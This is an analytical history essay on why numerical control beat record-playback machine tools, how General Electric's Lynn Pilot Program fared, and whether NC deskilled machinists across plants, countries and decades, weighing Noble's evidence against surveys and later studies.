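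Visitors had many criticisms. If someone used a template to make the recording, any error in the template went onto the tape. The motors added errors during both recording and playback, so if they were off by up to a thousandth of an inch each time, the part could be off by two thousandths. The equipment used about two hundred electronic tubes, which seemed likely to cause trouble on a shop floor. The engineers had difficulty stopping and restarting a recording, and had not yet managed to play a tape back faster than they had recorded it. Some visitors also asked why anyone who already had a template would need a tape. The engineers answered that a shop could use a cheap template once and throw it away, but they seem to have persuaded few people.

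GE also limited record-playback's chances by dealing only with machine-tool builders, which tended to resist anything that made their existing designs obsolete. Palmer thought machine shops would have wanted record-playback if they had heard of it. But Holmes said some thirty years later, "Record-playback was ahead of its time in that no one wanted it." He also recalled that the money ran out before his team could fix the faults visitors had pointed out, and that GE moved him to other work around 1950.

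Record-playback also could not produce parts that no machinist could make. The Air Force was becoming interested in machines that moved along five axes, the usual three directions plus a tilting cutter and a rotating table. Nobody could guide all five by hand, so there were no movements to record. This was a real limit, although Noble estimates that more than 90% of metalworking was within a machinist's abilities.

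Most of these objections were true, but on their own they do not explain why record-playback lost. NC had equally serious problems in the early 1950s. It was complicated and expensive, and MIT's machine had about 250 tubes, even more than GE's. The Air Force paid for years of work on those problems, while Holmes's team could not get the money to finish its prototype. The Air Force had a technical reason to keep paying, because it expected NC to make five-axis parts and could not expect this of record-playback. That reason did not apply to a shop that made brackets and shafts.

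### What the engineers remembered

The evidence that control was a motive comes largely from what GE engineers said afterward. On pages 163 to 166, Noble reports several of them recalling a remark by an engineer from a leading machine-tool company: "Do what I say, not what I do." The engineer wanted to give the machine instructions rather than have it copy a person. This could mean that copying limited the machine to what a machinist could already do, or that management, not the machinist, should decide what the machine did, and Noble thinks it meant both.

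Earl Troup, who worked on industrial applications, said that with record-playback the machinist kept control of speeds, the number of cuts and output. With numerical control (NC), he said, control moved to management, "and why shouldn't we have control over it?" Orrin Livingston, a consulting engineer on the project, recalled that managers liked NC because they could stay in their offices, write down what they wanted, and avoid arguments. John Dutcher, another consulting engineer, described a request from Bethlehem Steel for an automatic machine to grind steel rolls. The company complained that its operators would finish only so many rolls a day, perhaps eight, "no matter what", and wanted a machine that would take this decision away from them. Dutcher said record-playback could not have done this.

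These men had worked on the system or close to it, and Troup was not admitting wrongdoing, because he thought management was right. Their agreement is good evidence that control was one of the attractions of NC, but weaker evidence of how much control counted at the time. They were speaking decades later, after NC had won, and may have explained the result in terms that had become familiar by then. Dutcher's example also shows how hard it is to separate control from cost, since a steel company that wants more than eight rolls a day wants both more control and lower costs.

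At least one of these recollections seems to have the wrong date. Palmer said that GE made no effort to promote record-playback after 1949 because it had accepted a multimillion-dollar order for NC equipment. But Parsons received his $200,000 contract only in June 1949, and MIT had no machine to demonstrate until the spring of 1951. GE was still offering record-playback for a Lockheed machine that summer. The large NC order probably came later than Palmer remembered, but it may well have ended the project. If it did, GE dropped record-playback partly because a big customer was paying for NC instead.

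The Air Force was the most important buyer, but its reasons are harder to recover because its records on the project were destroyed before Noble began his research, as he explains in his acknowledgments. He had to reconstruct its motives from MIT's archives, Parsons's diary and interviews. He was also not a neutral interviewer. He described himself as a scholar, a journalist and an activist, according to a memorial from the Society for the History of Technology, and wrote in a later preface that he had intended the book as a contribution to the labor movement. This is no reason to dismiss the quotations, but a reader might want more documents from the period.

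One such document concerns a different machine, a control called Specialmatic that let an operator program a lathe himself. F. P. Caruthers, an engineer on Long Island, designed it so that the operator put a set of steel keys into a drum in the order of the operations and set the speeds with dials. In an assessment written at the time, L. A. Leifer, an engineer at the Gisholt Machine Tool Company, listed among its "unfavorable features" that the set-up man and operator decided the sequence and speed of the work. He wrote that the system did not help "close production control by management".

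Other reasons mattered even in this case. Leifer thought tape control would save set-up time, and the company that made Specialmatic had too little money to promote it widely. Workers' representatives did not fight for it either. At a trade show in 1960, Caruthers urged a senior official of the United Auto Workers to demand such machines and warned him that the alternative would wipe out workers and their unions. The official showed some interest, but the union did not follow up.

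### Three causes, not one

According to the publisher's summary of Noble's book, managers rejected the alternatives to NC because they wanted control. The book itself gives three causes. On pages 84 and 85, Noble says that military requirements and engineers' technical ambitions started the development of NC, and that these fitted well with what managers wanted. Control over production helped make NC attractive to industry, he says, but was not the original inspiration. He returns to all three causes on page 167 and adds that NC seemed a step closer to the fully automatic factory.

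Writers in the engineering press gave most weight to military demand. ASME's *Vault // 1958* (1958) explained that supersonic aircraft and missiles had to combine maximum strength with minimum weight, so manufacturers wanted to machine sections whole rather than rivet or weld them together. East Tennessee State University's course page similarly says that jet engines made aircraft faster and put more stress on their frames.

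Noble accepts that the Air Force needed these parts but denies that the need was absolute. In a footnote on page 85, he says Soviet designers got their performance from bigger engines and simpler aircraft. The Soviet MiG-19 had an engine thrust of 0.70 times its weight, compared with 0.38 for the American F-86. So the demand for NC followed from an earlier choice about what kind of aircraft to build. This is a fair point about the Air Force, but a manufacturer with an order for the American design could not choose a simpler one.

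Promoters also said office programming was convenient for military and commercial users. In July 1956, Modern Machine Shop described a system in which a company could prepare a tape at "a planning desk in one city" and send it by telephone to a machine anywhere in the world. But Lloyd Sponaugle, who applied for a record-playback patent in 1944, had already proposed sending recordings over long-distance lines, so the Air Force could have sent tapes to distant machines without taking the programming away from machinists.

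### Would record-playback have succeeded?

The best witness for record-playback was Thomas Edwards, a manufacturing specialist with long experience in metalworking, who monitored the MIT project for the Air Force in 1951. He argued in his reports that recording motion would probably be much cheaper for machine tools because it needed no computer. MIT's system needed 15,000 commands a minute, and he thought numerical methods made more sense for tasks that needed a hundred or fewer. He complained that MIT was not comparing the two methods objectively. William Pease, who led the MIT project, told Brown that Edwards's doubts were unjustified because nobody had yet studied tape preparation properly. Edwards left the Air Force soon afterward. His superior, Joseph Columbro, later said that Edwards had convinced him, but that those higher up thought they had already spent too much on NC to try something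 else.

Edwards did help to get record-playback one order. Giddings and Lewis, a machine-tool builder, won a contract to make a milling machine for Lockheed with GE's recorder as the control. Dutcher and a colleague from Giddings and Lewis predicted that it would halve the time needed to make each wing skin. Giddings and Lewis changed the plan before this could be tested. It kept GE's playback equipment on the machine, but instead of recording a machinist, it used a computer in a separate room to produce the magnetic tapes from numbers. This kept delicate electronics off the shop floor, which was a practical advantage, but it also removed the operator from the making of the tape.

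There is some evidence that recording could work outside a laboratory. Erik Christenson, a consultant to Britain's Trades Union Congress, found six record-playback boring machines in use in Britain in 1968. Companies also programmed industrial robots by recording movements, and Noble notes that this was the dominant method until shortly before he wrote. These examples make it hard to argue that the principle was unsound. But we don't know whether record-playback would have been reliable and cheap enough for thousands of small machine shops, because no company spent the money to find out.

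James Fallows and B. Kuttner disagreed about Noble's book in an exchange in the *New York Review of Books*. Fallows, who had reviewed the book, admired its careful account of how NC came about but was much less persuaded by its implication that automation almost inevitably deskills workers. Kuttner, who ran a computer tool and die company, wrote that the aerospace firms Noble had studied owned fewer than 10% of the NC machines in use, and that NC was mostly a tool for small job shops. If he was right, a technique that the Air Force had paid for eventually became useful to firms with quite different needs. That would not change why NC was originally chosen, but it would count against the idea that only military money could sustain it.

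Noble suggested on page 166 that record-playback might have kept programming in the hands of machinists and given them more influence over later machines, but added that "such speculation is just that". He was right to be careful, because the technique did not guarantee this. Edwards wanted companies to make recordings on a small office version of the milling machine, to keep production machines free. Christenson found that the British machinists still controlled their six machines, but he expected most firms to move such decisions to the planning department eventually. Noble wrote in 2010 that alternative technologies do not change relations between managers and workers by themselves, but reflect changes that have already happened. If so, managers determined to take programming away from machinists could probably have done it with record-playback too.

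## Did numerical control give managers the control they wanted?

Many managers who bought numerically controlled machines wanted to move decisions from the shop floor to the office. Earl Lundgren, who published a study of seven midwestern shops in 1969, called this "a prime interest in each subject company". In chapters 9 to 11 of *Forces of Production*, Noble shows that managers replaced many workers but gained much less control than they had hoped for over those who stayed. At a General Electric plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, trying to gain that control may also have cost the company money.

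### What managers said they wanted

Lundgren looked at two job shops and five production shops, each with at least three numerically controlled (NC) machines. Most of the companies thought the skill was now in the machine, so a semi-skilled operator would do. A few still wanted skilled operators, who could cope with bad castings and help test new tapes. The Center for Policy Alternatives at MIT surveyed about two dozen firms and reported in 1978 "a definite thrust toward deskilling" of NC operators. It also found that some unions resisted deskilling, and that some managers hesitated because an unskilled operator might wreck an expensive machine.

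NC also gave managers a new way to set the standard for a day's work. On a conventional machine, a time-study engineer estimated how long a job should take, and workers could dispute the estimate. With NC, a computer could calculate the program's running time, which managers called "tape time". Warner and Swasey, a lathe manufacturer in Cleveland, based its incentive pay on tape time plus allowances for loading, unloading and a fixed number of operator interventions. Boeing calculated its standards to the hundredth of a minute. One operator there said the times were always wrong because a speck of dust could stop the tape reader and operators often had to slow the cut to get a good part.

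The MIT interviewers asked supervisors at the Torrin Company in Connecticut, where much of the programming was simple, why operators didn't do it themselves. The supervisors first said that operators would have to know how to set cutting speeds, but conceded that the same people already set them on conventional machines. Then they said operators couldn't understand the programming language, although the interviewers had seen operators checking the punched tapes for mistakes. Finally they said, "We don't want people on the floor making programs." This is better evidence of motive than an engineer's memory thirty years later, because the supervisors were explaining a current policy and gave up their technical reasons one at a time. The exchange doesn't show that they valued control for its own sake. They added that operators could beat them "in a thousand ways", so they were probably worried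 about output too.

In some plants NC did what its buyers wanted. Hamilton Standard, in Connecticut, halved its shop-floor workforce between 1969 and 1979 while output rose every year. After one dispute at General Electric, leaders of the United Electrical Workers reported that nine machinists had been displaced and three were still employed, at 20 cents an hour more, while production had risen 300% and labor costs had fallen 75%.

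### Machines that could not run alone

The first factory installations went badly. Jack Rosenberg, of the control manufacturer ECS, called 1958 "the year of shock". The factories were hot and full of electrical noise, the floors shook, and the maintenance staff did not know electronics. Faulty programs, careless operation and poor design tore several machines apart. In 1959 the machines stood idle about 80% of the time, partly because they broke down and partly because programmers could not keep them supplied with tapes. As late as 1972, the Numerical Control Society, which existed to promote NC and so had little reason to exaggerate its problems, estimated that half the machines in use did not satisfy the managers who had bought them.

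Even a machine in good order needed a worker with judgment beside it, because castings vary, cutters wear down, and metal springs back when unclamped. John Glavin, who ran a $300,000 boring mill at Westinghouse, once had a tape with eighty positions that skipped from the thirty-ninth to the forty-first. He was supposed to report this and wait perhaps two hours for a new tape, but he put in the missing step by hand. Another tape moved the table sideways while a two-inch drill was seven inches deep in the metal. The machine threw the drill fifty feet and knocked off his helper's hat. After that, Glavin made sure he understood the tapes, which his employer had not asked him to do but benefited from.

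Most NC machines had an override, a dial that let the operator slow the cut below the programmed speed. At TRW in Cleveland, supervisors noticed that operators on every shift had set it to 80%. Some managers wanted to lock the dials, but others knew that operators needed them to make good parts. So the managers had programmers set the speeds at 120% of what they wanted, and with the dials at 80% the machines ran at 96% of the intended speed. At Brown and Sharpe in Rhode Island, the operators chose 70% and the managers 130%, which comes to 91%.

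By then nobody thought the speeds on the tape were right, and a new operator who trusted them would have cut much too fast. Managers also had no good way to tell how much of the slowing was meant to restrict output and how much was meant to protect the part. Hamilton Standard fitted switches that disconnected the dial without the operator's knowledge. This stopped operators from restricting output, but it also kept them from using the dial to save a part when the program was wrong.

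Several companies, including TRW and Boeing, eventually raised the grade and pay of NC operators. Unions also won back some of the work. When General Motors gave the programming of a new NC drill in Detroit to an engineer in 1960, the United Auto Workers objected that toolmakers had always planned such jobs, and an arbitrator agreed the following year. The machinists' union studied twenty-two plants in 1969 and concluded that pay and grading depended on the strength and negotiating skill of the local union rather than on the technology. This fits the variety of arrangements that other researchers found, though the conclusion also suited the union. Later surveys examined the separate question of whether machinists' skill fell overall.

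Operators had much of their bargaining power because the machines worked badly without them. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove this kind of dependence.

### When a wage cut loses money

Whether paying NC operators less saves money depends on how much the machine costs to own. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an NC machine costs $6,000 a month in depreciation, interest and other fixed costs. That comes to $20 an hour if the shop uses it for 300 hours a month, and $40 an hour if the shop uses it for 150.

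Now suppose that operators are on duty for all 300 hours, at $10 an hour, and keep the machine cutting the whole time. The month costs $9,000, or $30 for each hour of cutting. The manager lowers the wage by $2 an hour and saves $600. The operators stop fixing small problems themselves and wait for maintenance, so the machine stands idle for twenty hours. The month now costs $8,400 for 280 hours of cutting, which is still $30 an hour. If cutting falls to 150 hours, each hour costs $56.

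On an old lathe with fixed costs of only $600 a month, the same wage cut would still break even after fifty idle hours. Managers used to conventional machines could therefore have kept a pay policy that had worked reasonably well and found that it no longer did.

The example assumes that the wage cut causes the idle hours, which a historian has to prove. It also leaves out the programmers, computer time and extra supervision that NC required. These often cost more than the shop saved on operators, according to Noble, although they appeared in a different department's accounts.

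Managers often had no reliable figures. In 1975 the U.S. General Accounting Office found that companies justifying an NC purchase usually claimed direct labor as the largest saving, and that they could easily adjust their assumptions to get a favorable answer. The economist Michael Piore interviewed manufacturing engineers and found a general bias toward machines. One told him that if a comparison slightly favored labor, "I would mechanize anyway." Companies may therefore have bought some machines out of professional habit, without carefully calculating the effect on either profit or control.

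### Two pay grades at Lynn

GE employed about ten thousand industrial workers at its River Works in Lynn, where it made small aircraft engines. It paid conventional lathe operators at grade R-19 and NC lathe operators two grades lower, at R-17, although the two groups often made the same parts. GE argued that the tape had replaced the operator's judgment. The workers' union, Local 201 of the International Union of Electrical Workers, replied that operators constantly had to step in, above all with a new program, which had a more than 90% chance of containing an error.

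The lower grade soon caused trouble for GE as well. New employees took NC jobs to get into the plant and transferred to better-paid work as soon as they could. Few stayed long enough to learn the machines properly, and scrap increased. Supervisors with production quotas to meet quietly began paying some operators more.

In December 1963 the NC operators filed a group complaint. GE rejected it at every stage and refused to let an arbitrator decide. On October 6, 1964, after learning that two colleagues were secretly getting the R-19 rate, the operators walked out. About six hundred people joined the strike, which lasted a week and ended when GE agreed to review the grade.

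During the review GE offered to pay R-19 if the union would accept new rules on layoffs and transfers. The rules would have made it harder for workers with more seniority to move into the NC area, and the union refused, seeing them as a threat to seniority everywhere. GE's own pay specialist then upheld R-17, and the company would not show the union the report. On January 22, 1965, Local 201 began a plant-wide strike that lasted twenty-eight days and won the higher grade. GE's offer suggests that it had never ruled out paying NC operators more, provided that it got more say over who they were.

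The new grade did not solve the production problems. GE wanted the tape to control each machine 80% of the time, and sent time-study engineers to check. This target was awkward because operators sometimes had to stop the program to save a part, which lowered the percentage. They also found the engineers easy to fool. They could stretch a twenty-minute job to an hour and a half by running the rough-cut program on a part that needed only finishing, presumably with the tape in control throughout. Some told their supervisors, "If you treat us like button-pushers, we'll work like button-pushers." By 1968, the building with GE's most advanced machines had the highest scrap rate and the lowest productivity in the plant.

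### The Pilot Program

GE had fifty-two NC machines at Lynn by then, worth more than $5 million, and planned to double the number. A group of managers studied the problem and, unusually, blamed GE's design of the jobs rather than the workers. They concluded that the jobs gave operators no reason to care about the result. In the fall of 1968 the company started the Pilot Program, with seven lathes, twenty-one operators and three leaders over three shifts. The operators had no foreman. They checked new programs, inspected their first parts, did minor repairs, chose their own lunch breaks and received a 10% bonus.

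Managers also offered the program because they hoped it would make another change easier to accept. They wanted to abolish piecework for about 120 other workers, who had learned to earn more from it than GE wished to pay. They told the union they would consider any incentive system "that we can control". The program was therefore close to what Friedman called responsible autonomy.

The early results were mixed. In interviews in March 1969, one manager said productivity was rising and another said the machines were in use no more than before. In June 1970 GE let the operators take over scheduling and most of the paperwork, and Noble reports that output and machine use rose at once. Austin De Groat, who managed the program and believed in it, produced figures showing a net saving of $190,000 for 1970. Yet in early 1971 he told his superior that GE had not enabled the operator "to be significantly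 more productive". GE extended the program to about sixty workers that spring, paying the original members a 16% bonus and the newcomers 10%.

Nobody could settle whether it was working, because there was no agreed baseline. When the union asked for figures on scrap and idle time in 1968, GE said it had none. R. D. Grimes, a General Motors executive, visited in 1972 and was impressed. He reported that GE's managers knew costs had improved but could not prove it without a baseline.

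That July, GE told the union that it saw no significant fall in labor cost, no better use of the machines and no change in quality. GE still measured machine use by tape time. The union objected that the operators had received new parts and short production runs, which take more setup, and that managers had often failed to keep the machines supplied with work. Both points are reasonable, but the union had no figures of its own.

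In 1974 GE said it would withdraw. A new plant manager, D. W. Cameron, agreed to a further trial, but he brought back the foremen and fixed lunch breaks. Relations quickly got worse. One morning a manager told the operators to shut down their machines and sweep the floor, then forgot to tell them to stop, so they swept all day. GE ended the program on April 7, 1975. The operators stayed at R-19, and the company phased out their bonus by 1979.

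### Why did General Electric end it?

GE's managers said that the measurements showed no gain, that the area was difficult to manage, and that they could not have two pay rates for similar work. They also feared for the company-wide wage structure. One manager said that the program cost $800,000 a year and that GE had received only "no foreman and reduced scrap for a while".

Noble concludes that, for owners and managers, "production is secondary, power primary". He thinks GE knowingly gave up profitable production to keep its authority. He has one very good document for this, a 1971 memorandum in which Don Sorenson, GE's corporate manager of employee relations, asked about the long-term implications of "delegating management responsibilities to hourly employees, especially in a unionized plant". But Sorenson also asked in the memorandum whether GE was paying too much.

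The order in which GE took things away also supports him. GE brought back the foremen in 1974 while it was still paying the bonuses, which continued for up to four years after the program ended. A company that objected mainly to the expense would more likely have stopped the bonuses and let the operators keep working without a foreman. Lynn managers had suggested something like this in 1972, and one operator remembered that some of his colleagues would have given up the money to keep the foremen out. But the bonuses also helped GE avoid labor conflict, since the final agreement let it stop paying anyone who took part in a slowdown.

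The evidence on cost is much weaker. At $800,000 a year for about sixty workers, the program would have cost over $13,000 per worker. A 16% bonus would come to that much only if the workers earned more than $80,000 a year, which no machinist did in 1974, so the estimate either includes a lot besides the bonus or is wrong. De Groat's saving of $190,000, about $8,000 for each of the original two dozen members, is just as hard to check, because Noble doesn't break down either figure.

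His own argument that the program paid for itself is in a footnote on page 316. After the program ended, GE added two foremen and a production scheduler without increasing its indirect staff, by rearranging other people's duties. He infers that the managers had learned how to run the area better, or that the operators were still doing some of the extra work without extra pay. Both are possible, but neither shows the program saved more than it cost while it was running.

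GE could also have had a financial reason to stop a program that paid for itself in one building. A union official estimated that between 20% and 40% of the workers were on the R-19 rate, which at a plant of ten thousand would be two to four thousand people. A saving of $190,000 a year comes to $95 for each of two thousand workers, so even a small general raise would have used it up. Extending the program might have produced savings elsewhere too, but operators of conventional machines had cheaper equipment to keep busy.

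Noble writes that "it must be assumed" GE made its sacrifice willingly. But managers who trusted their tape-time figures would not have thought they were sacrificing anything. They may have misjudged the program's worth rather than been willing to make a sacrifice for power. Their continued use of the measure counts against them, because the union had told them for years why it was misleading.

He gives a case with better numbers from a General Foods dog-food factory in Topeka, Kansas. Teams of workers there took over many of the managers' decisions, and unit costs fell by 5% over four years, saving the company $1 million a year. The company turned against the arrangement anyway. *Business Week* explained that some managers and staff felt threatened, including engineers who saw workers doing engineering and personnel managers who saw them hiring. If this is right, the people defending their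 power were mostly employees protecting their own positions, at some expense to the shareholders. GE was also divided, since managers at Lynn had started the program and headquarters distrusted it. It is therefore too broad to say that "management" chose.

Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, proposed in 1975 to write up the union's and the company's versions of the Lynn program side by side, but GE declined. The history of the program therefore relies heavily on Noble. His account of events at Lynn is detailed, but his conclusion about capitalism goes well beyond them.

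After April 1975 the foremen at Lynn tightened the rules, and GE went back to judging the area by tape time. According to Noble, machine use, output and quality all fell, and the area again held up production in the rest of the plant. GE had chosen NC partly for control and had fought two strikes over what its operators were worth, but it still could not make the machines run well without their cooperation. It responded by again doubling its purchases of NC equipment and linking the machines to a central computer. People decided on each of these steps, so labor-process historians are right to ask who decided and why, but those who chose NC for control did not get the control they wanted.

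## Does the deskilling finding hold across plants, countries and decades?

The fight over numerical control (NC) at Lynn took place in one plant, and most of Noble's other evidence comes from large companies. This evidence doesn't establish whether machinists elsewhere lost skill. Writers on automation often answer that question by conflating three claims: that managers aimed to reduce skill, that skill fell, and that the technology required it to fall.

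Any one of these three claims can be true without the others. The employers who asked Roberts for a self-acting mule wanted to do without skilled spinners, but the spinners kept their place. An employer with more orders may split up a skilled job to fill them, and reduce skill without meaning to. If a machine could run only with unskilled operators, skill would fall whatever the manager wanted. Noble argued for the first claim and against the third. Braverman needed the second to hold quite generally, since he described a tendency for most workers under capitalism to lose skill.

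### Who owned the machines?

In the 1984 exchange in the *New York Review of Books*, Kuttner complained that Noble's argument did not work for the industry Noble had chosen. In Kuttner's own trade, tool and die making, over half of the companies had fewer than ten employees, and 90% had fewer than fifty. He cited a National Machine Tool Builders Association estimate that about 90% of NC machines were in small job shops like these, which make batches of parts to order.

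Kuttner explained that these shops bought NC because it suited batches of 50 to 2,000 fairly simple parts, such as a plate with dozens of holes in exact positions. A skilled worker could still make smaller batches by hand at a profit. Kuttner had never seen a shop change over successfully without an experienced machinist in control, and that machinist now planned the cutting as well as doing it. He called this the opposite of deskilling, though he granted that aerospace companies had separated programming from cutting.

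Fallows replied with an inventory from the trade magazine *American Machinist*. In 1983, plants with more than 100 employees had 60% of the numerically controlled machines, so shops with fewer than fifty cannot have had 90% of them. Fallows noted that a large General Motors plant might contain several job shops, which could explain such a high estimate, but Kuttner had said that he meant small firms.

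However, the same large plants also had 60% of all machine tools, so by 1983 NC was no more concentrated in them than machine tools in general. Fallows added that the smallest establishments were increasing their share. If NC had appealed mainly because it let big companies take decisions away from organized machinists, one would expect large plants to have had more than 60% of the NC machines.

Counting machines leaves out some differences between them, because a simple drilling machine counts the same as a five-axis mill. Still, the pattern means that Noble's plants were less typical of later NC users than a reader of his book might assume.

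### Who wrote the programs?

Kuttner's claim that machinists stayed in charge matters more than the question of who owned the machines. Maryellen Kelley (1990) tested something close to that claim in *New Process Technology, Job Design, and Work Organization*. She used a 1986–87 national survey of production managers at a random sample of manufacturing plants in twenty-one industries. The sampling took account of plant size so that the many small shops would not crowd out the few large plants. She compared plants that let blue-collar workers take on programming with plants that did not.

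Kelley compared plants by their technology and markets, their internal rules on jobs and promotion, their arrangements for dealing with labor, and the kind of organization they belonged to. Technology and product market alone did not determine whether workers got to program. Small plants in small firms tended to give workers the most opportunity to program, even after she allowed for technical and economic conditions. Economists who divide the labor market into good and bad segments would not have predicted this, since they generally expect large firms to have the better jobs.

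This evidence supports Kuttner on small shops, although managers may have overstated how much their workers did. Cost could explain the result even if the owners of these shops were no more enlightened than GE. A shop with five machinists would have to pay a sixth salary to move programming into an office, while a plant with five hundred could spread that cost.

The answer also depends on whether one counts workplaces or workers. Suppose a hundred shops with ten workers each let their machinists program, while one plant with a thousand workers leaves programming to office staff. About 99% of the workplaces have upgraded the machinist's job, but half of the workers are in the one that hasn't. Kuttner was thinking of workplaces and Braverman of workers, so both could be right about the same industry.

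In *Alternative Forms of Work Organization Under Programmable Automation*, Kelley (1989) concluded that white-collar and blue-collar workers shared control of programmable machines in US plants. Her findings fit neither Taylor's strict separation of planning from doing nor the more hopeful idea that workers would take over control of the machines.

Martin and Beach (1992), in *Technical and Symbolic Knowledge in CNC Machining*, interviewed people on both sides of this division to study how computer numerical control (CNC), which puts a computer at the machine, changed the way machinists think. Twenty of their thirty machinists had programmed CNC machines, and eleven of those had written at least a hundred programs. All twenty could also set up conventional machines. The seven engineers in the study had each written at least fifty programs, but five of them had never made a part on a machine.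 Both arrangements therefore existed in the same trade at the same time, though these numbers don't measure how common each was, because Martin and Beach wanted to compare people with different experience.

In an earlier case study, Martin and Beach found that a machinist with more CNC experience planned his work more abstractly, but that once he had mastered the programming language, he again thought mostly about machining. The people they interviewed later would not recommend a future workforce without traditional practical knowledge. So a machinist who learns to program may work less by sight and feel and more with symbols, and it isn't obvious whether he is more or less skilled than before.

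### Did managers generally want less skill?

Surveys of job design record what managers did, which is only indirect evidence of what they wanted. Kelley came closer to their motives in 1986, when she reexamined case studies from several countries, including some of her own. She identified three policies among managers who introduced programmable machines. One was scientific management, as Taylor understood it. The other two let workers participate, but one centered the design on the technology and the other on the workers. Lundgren had found in the 1960s that all seven companies he studied wanted to move decisions to the office, but Kelley's wider set of cases included managers who did not follow that policy.

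Managers in small shops could have mixed motives too. Kuttner quoted a job-shop operator who liked to give NC equipment to "an average guy", because the others would think they could use it too, which created "a little competition". Kuttner saw no threat to the workers in this remark, but a skilled machinist might reasonably have taken it to mean that he was now easier to replace.

Profit is an obvious motive in all these cases. Employers introduce new technology primarily to raise profits by making workers more productive, according to an article on NC in Science for the People, a magazine of the American left. This is an assertion rather than a finding, but it is a sensible reminder from people who had no wish to defend employers. Managers who wanted less skilled machinists were common enough to matter, but the evidence doesn't justify attributing that aim to managers in general.

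### The same machines in different countries

Kelley's review found no overriding pattern of deskilling, and little evidence of a general rise in skill either. The effect on skill seemed to depend on the form of the technology, the system of industrial relations, unexpected technical problems, and how the plant had organized work before. If NC itself required programmers in an office and unskilled operators on the floor, countries that bought the machines should have ended up with much the same arrangement.

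Sorge, Hartmann and colleagues (1982), in *New Technology and Craftsmen's Skills in Great Britain and West Germany*, suspected that CNC would mainly benefit white-collar departments in Britain and would support craft workers in Germany. They suspected this because German companies trained and employed noticeably more skilled workers, and their foremen and managers knew more about production engineering. British companies reserved apprenticeships for more of a "status elite" and relied on larger technical departments, whose staff had separate careers from line managers. They noted that Lay and Rempp had already tentatively confirmed the German half of the conjecture.

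This variation weakens Braverman's argument but supports Noble's. Britain and West Germany both had capitalist economies, so Braverman's argument predicts the same tendency in both. If German employers left programming with craft workers, then employers' need to get work out of people was not enough to produce deskilling. Foster's reply, that other forces modify the tendency, doesn't help much if those forces regularly decide the outcome. Noble claimed that technology did not dictate how companies organized work, so he only needs to show that firms with comparable machines organized it differently.

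Bryn Jones, in *Destruction or redistribution of engineering skills?* (1982), discussed the Marxist writers who presented deskilling as a necessary law of capitalism. His title raises the possibility that skill moves from one group to another rather than disappearing. Braverman had himself described knowledge moving from workers to engineers, so redistribution would count against him only where much of the skill stayed on the shop floor or came back to it.

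Noble's claim also has a limit, because even when a machine leaves managers a choice, something else can restrict it. A British manager in 1982 could not simply decide to hire workers trained in the German system, which had developed over decades and which nobody in his firm had chosen. Sorge and colleagues conjectured that work traditions would stay stable and only take new forms with microelectronics. If they were right, technological determinism is false, but many managers still had less choice than the labor-process reply requires. An outcome that follows from national traditions, without anyone in particular deciding on it, has something in common with drift.

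Norway is a better example of a deliberate choice. According to lecture notes on Noble's 1979 essay, workers' rights laws there required companies to work with the union when they introduced new technology. When CNC arrived, all operators also trained as programmers, and programmers learned to work with operators so that they could make adjustments. This is evidence that the law could change who did the programming, but we can't tell from it whether Norwegian plants produced parts as cheaply as plants that kept programming in the office.

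The machines also differed somewhat between countries. Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith (2022), in *Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of US Manufacturing*, describe how Japanese toolmakers in the 1960s, with government support, developed cheaper controls for local metalworking firms. American machines had sensors to check the position of the cutting edge. The Japanese toolmakers left out the sensors and assumed the tool had moved without error. Their controls were not precise enough for aircraft at first, but they suited other industries and cost much less. By 1981 Japan supplied more than 60% of the world market for CNC lathes, and the United States about 10%.

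Japan's success supports Noble's view that the Air Force had paid for one of several workable designs, and that it was a poor design for most firms. It offers much less support for record-playback, because the Japanese machines also used numerical control.

Some evidence also suggests that technology pushed different countries in a common direction. *Implications of Skill-Biased Technological Change* (Berman, Bound and Machin, 1997) found that increases in demand for skill were concentrated in the same manufacturing industries across developed countries. New technology could explain this pattern more easily than national traditions could. The two findings are compatible if technology affects how many skilled people an industry needs, and firms, unions and training systems affect which of those people write the programs.

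### Did skill fall?

Researchers disagreed about whether skill had fallen at all. Spenner (1983), in *Deciphering Prometheus*, pointed out that the answer depended on the type of study. Studies of the whole workforce suggested little net change in the years before he wrote, while case studies recorded larger rises and falls in particular lines of work. One difficulty is that average skill can change because the jobs themselves change or because the mix of jobs does.

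Suppose, with invented scores, that an industry employs fifty machinists in jobs rated 8 for skill and fifty laborers in jobs rated 2. The average is 5. A new machine then lowers the machinists' jobs to 6, and forty laborers lose their jobs. The average rises to about 5.3, although nobody's job has become more skilled. A researcher who studied only the machinists would report deskilling, while one who studied the whole industry would report a slight rise in average skill.

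Attewell (1987), in *The Deskilling Controversy*, criticized the deskilling thesis on theoretical, empirical and methodological grounds, using both earlier research and his own. By 1990 many theorists tended to dismiss the thesis, but Vallas (1990), in *The Concept of Skill*, thought the findings were still equivocal. He defended case studies but admitted that they cannot measure changes in the mix of jobs. Noble's account of Lynn has this limit, because it describes in detail what happened to lathe operators but does not measure the balance between operators, programmers and maintenance staff in American industry.

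The best evidence on that balance comes from Boustan and colleagues. Companies that bought CNC machines probably differed from other companies in many ways, so simply comparing the two groups could mislead. Boustan and colleagues instead calculated how exposed each of seven metalworking industries was to CNC. They combined the mix of tools each industry owned in 1958 with the speed at which the world's main exporters converted each type of tool to CNC.

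For example, suppose CNC machines make up 50% of all lathe exports up to a given year and 25% of grinding machine exports. An industry whose tools were 60% lathes and 40% grinding machines in 1958 would have an exposure of 30 + 10, or 40%. One with 20% lathes and 80% grinding machines would have an exposure of 10 + 20, or 30%. Grinding was harder to automate, so the nature of the work influenced which industries changed first.

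Boustan and colleagues used exports from Japan, Germany and Italy and left out American toolmakers, who might have been responding to American buyers. This makes it more likely that the results are effects of CNC itself. But it also deliberately leaves out the decisions of American managers, which Noble wanted to explain, so the study can't show why anyone bought the machines.

In the June 2024 revision, a ten-percentage-point difference in exposure, roughly the gap between aircraft and motor vehicles in 1990, was associated with about 9% more value added per worker and about 11% fewer production workers. Employment of people with no more than a high school education fell by between 14% and 21%, while employment of college graduates rose by about 19%. The rise for graduates is less certain, because it disappeared when Boustan and colleagues excluded precision mechanisms, the most exposed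 industry. Even without that industry, less-educated workers did worse than graduates.

This resembles Braverman's picture of knowledge collecting among engineers while other workers lose out. But schooling is a rough measure of skill, and the number of production workers doesn't measure how much the remaining ones needed to know. Boustan and colleagues cite two earlier studies that examined skill more closely, and their findings seem to conflict. Keefe found in 1991 that machine shops with CNC replaced machinists with less skilled machine tenders. Bartel, Ichniowski and Shaw found in 2007 that plants with CNC required more skill from newly hired operators. Both could be right, since an industry can employ fewer machinists and more operators while requiring new operators to know more than earlier ones did.

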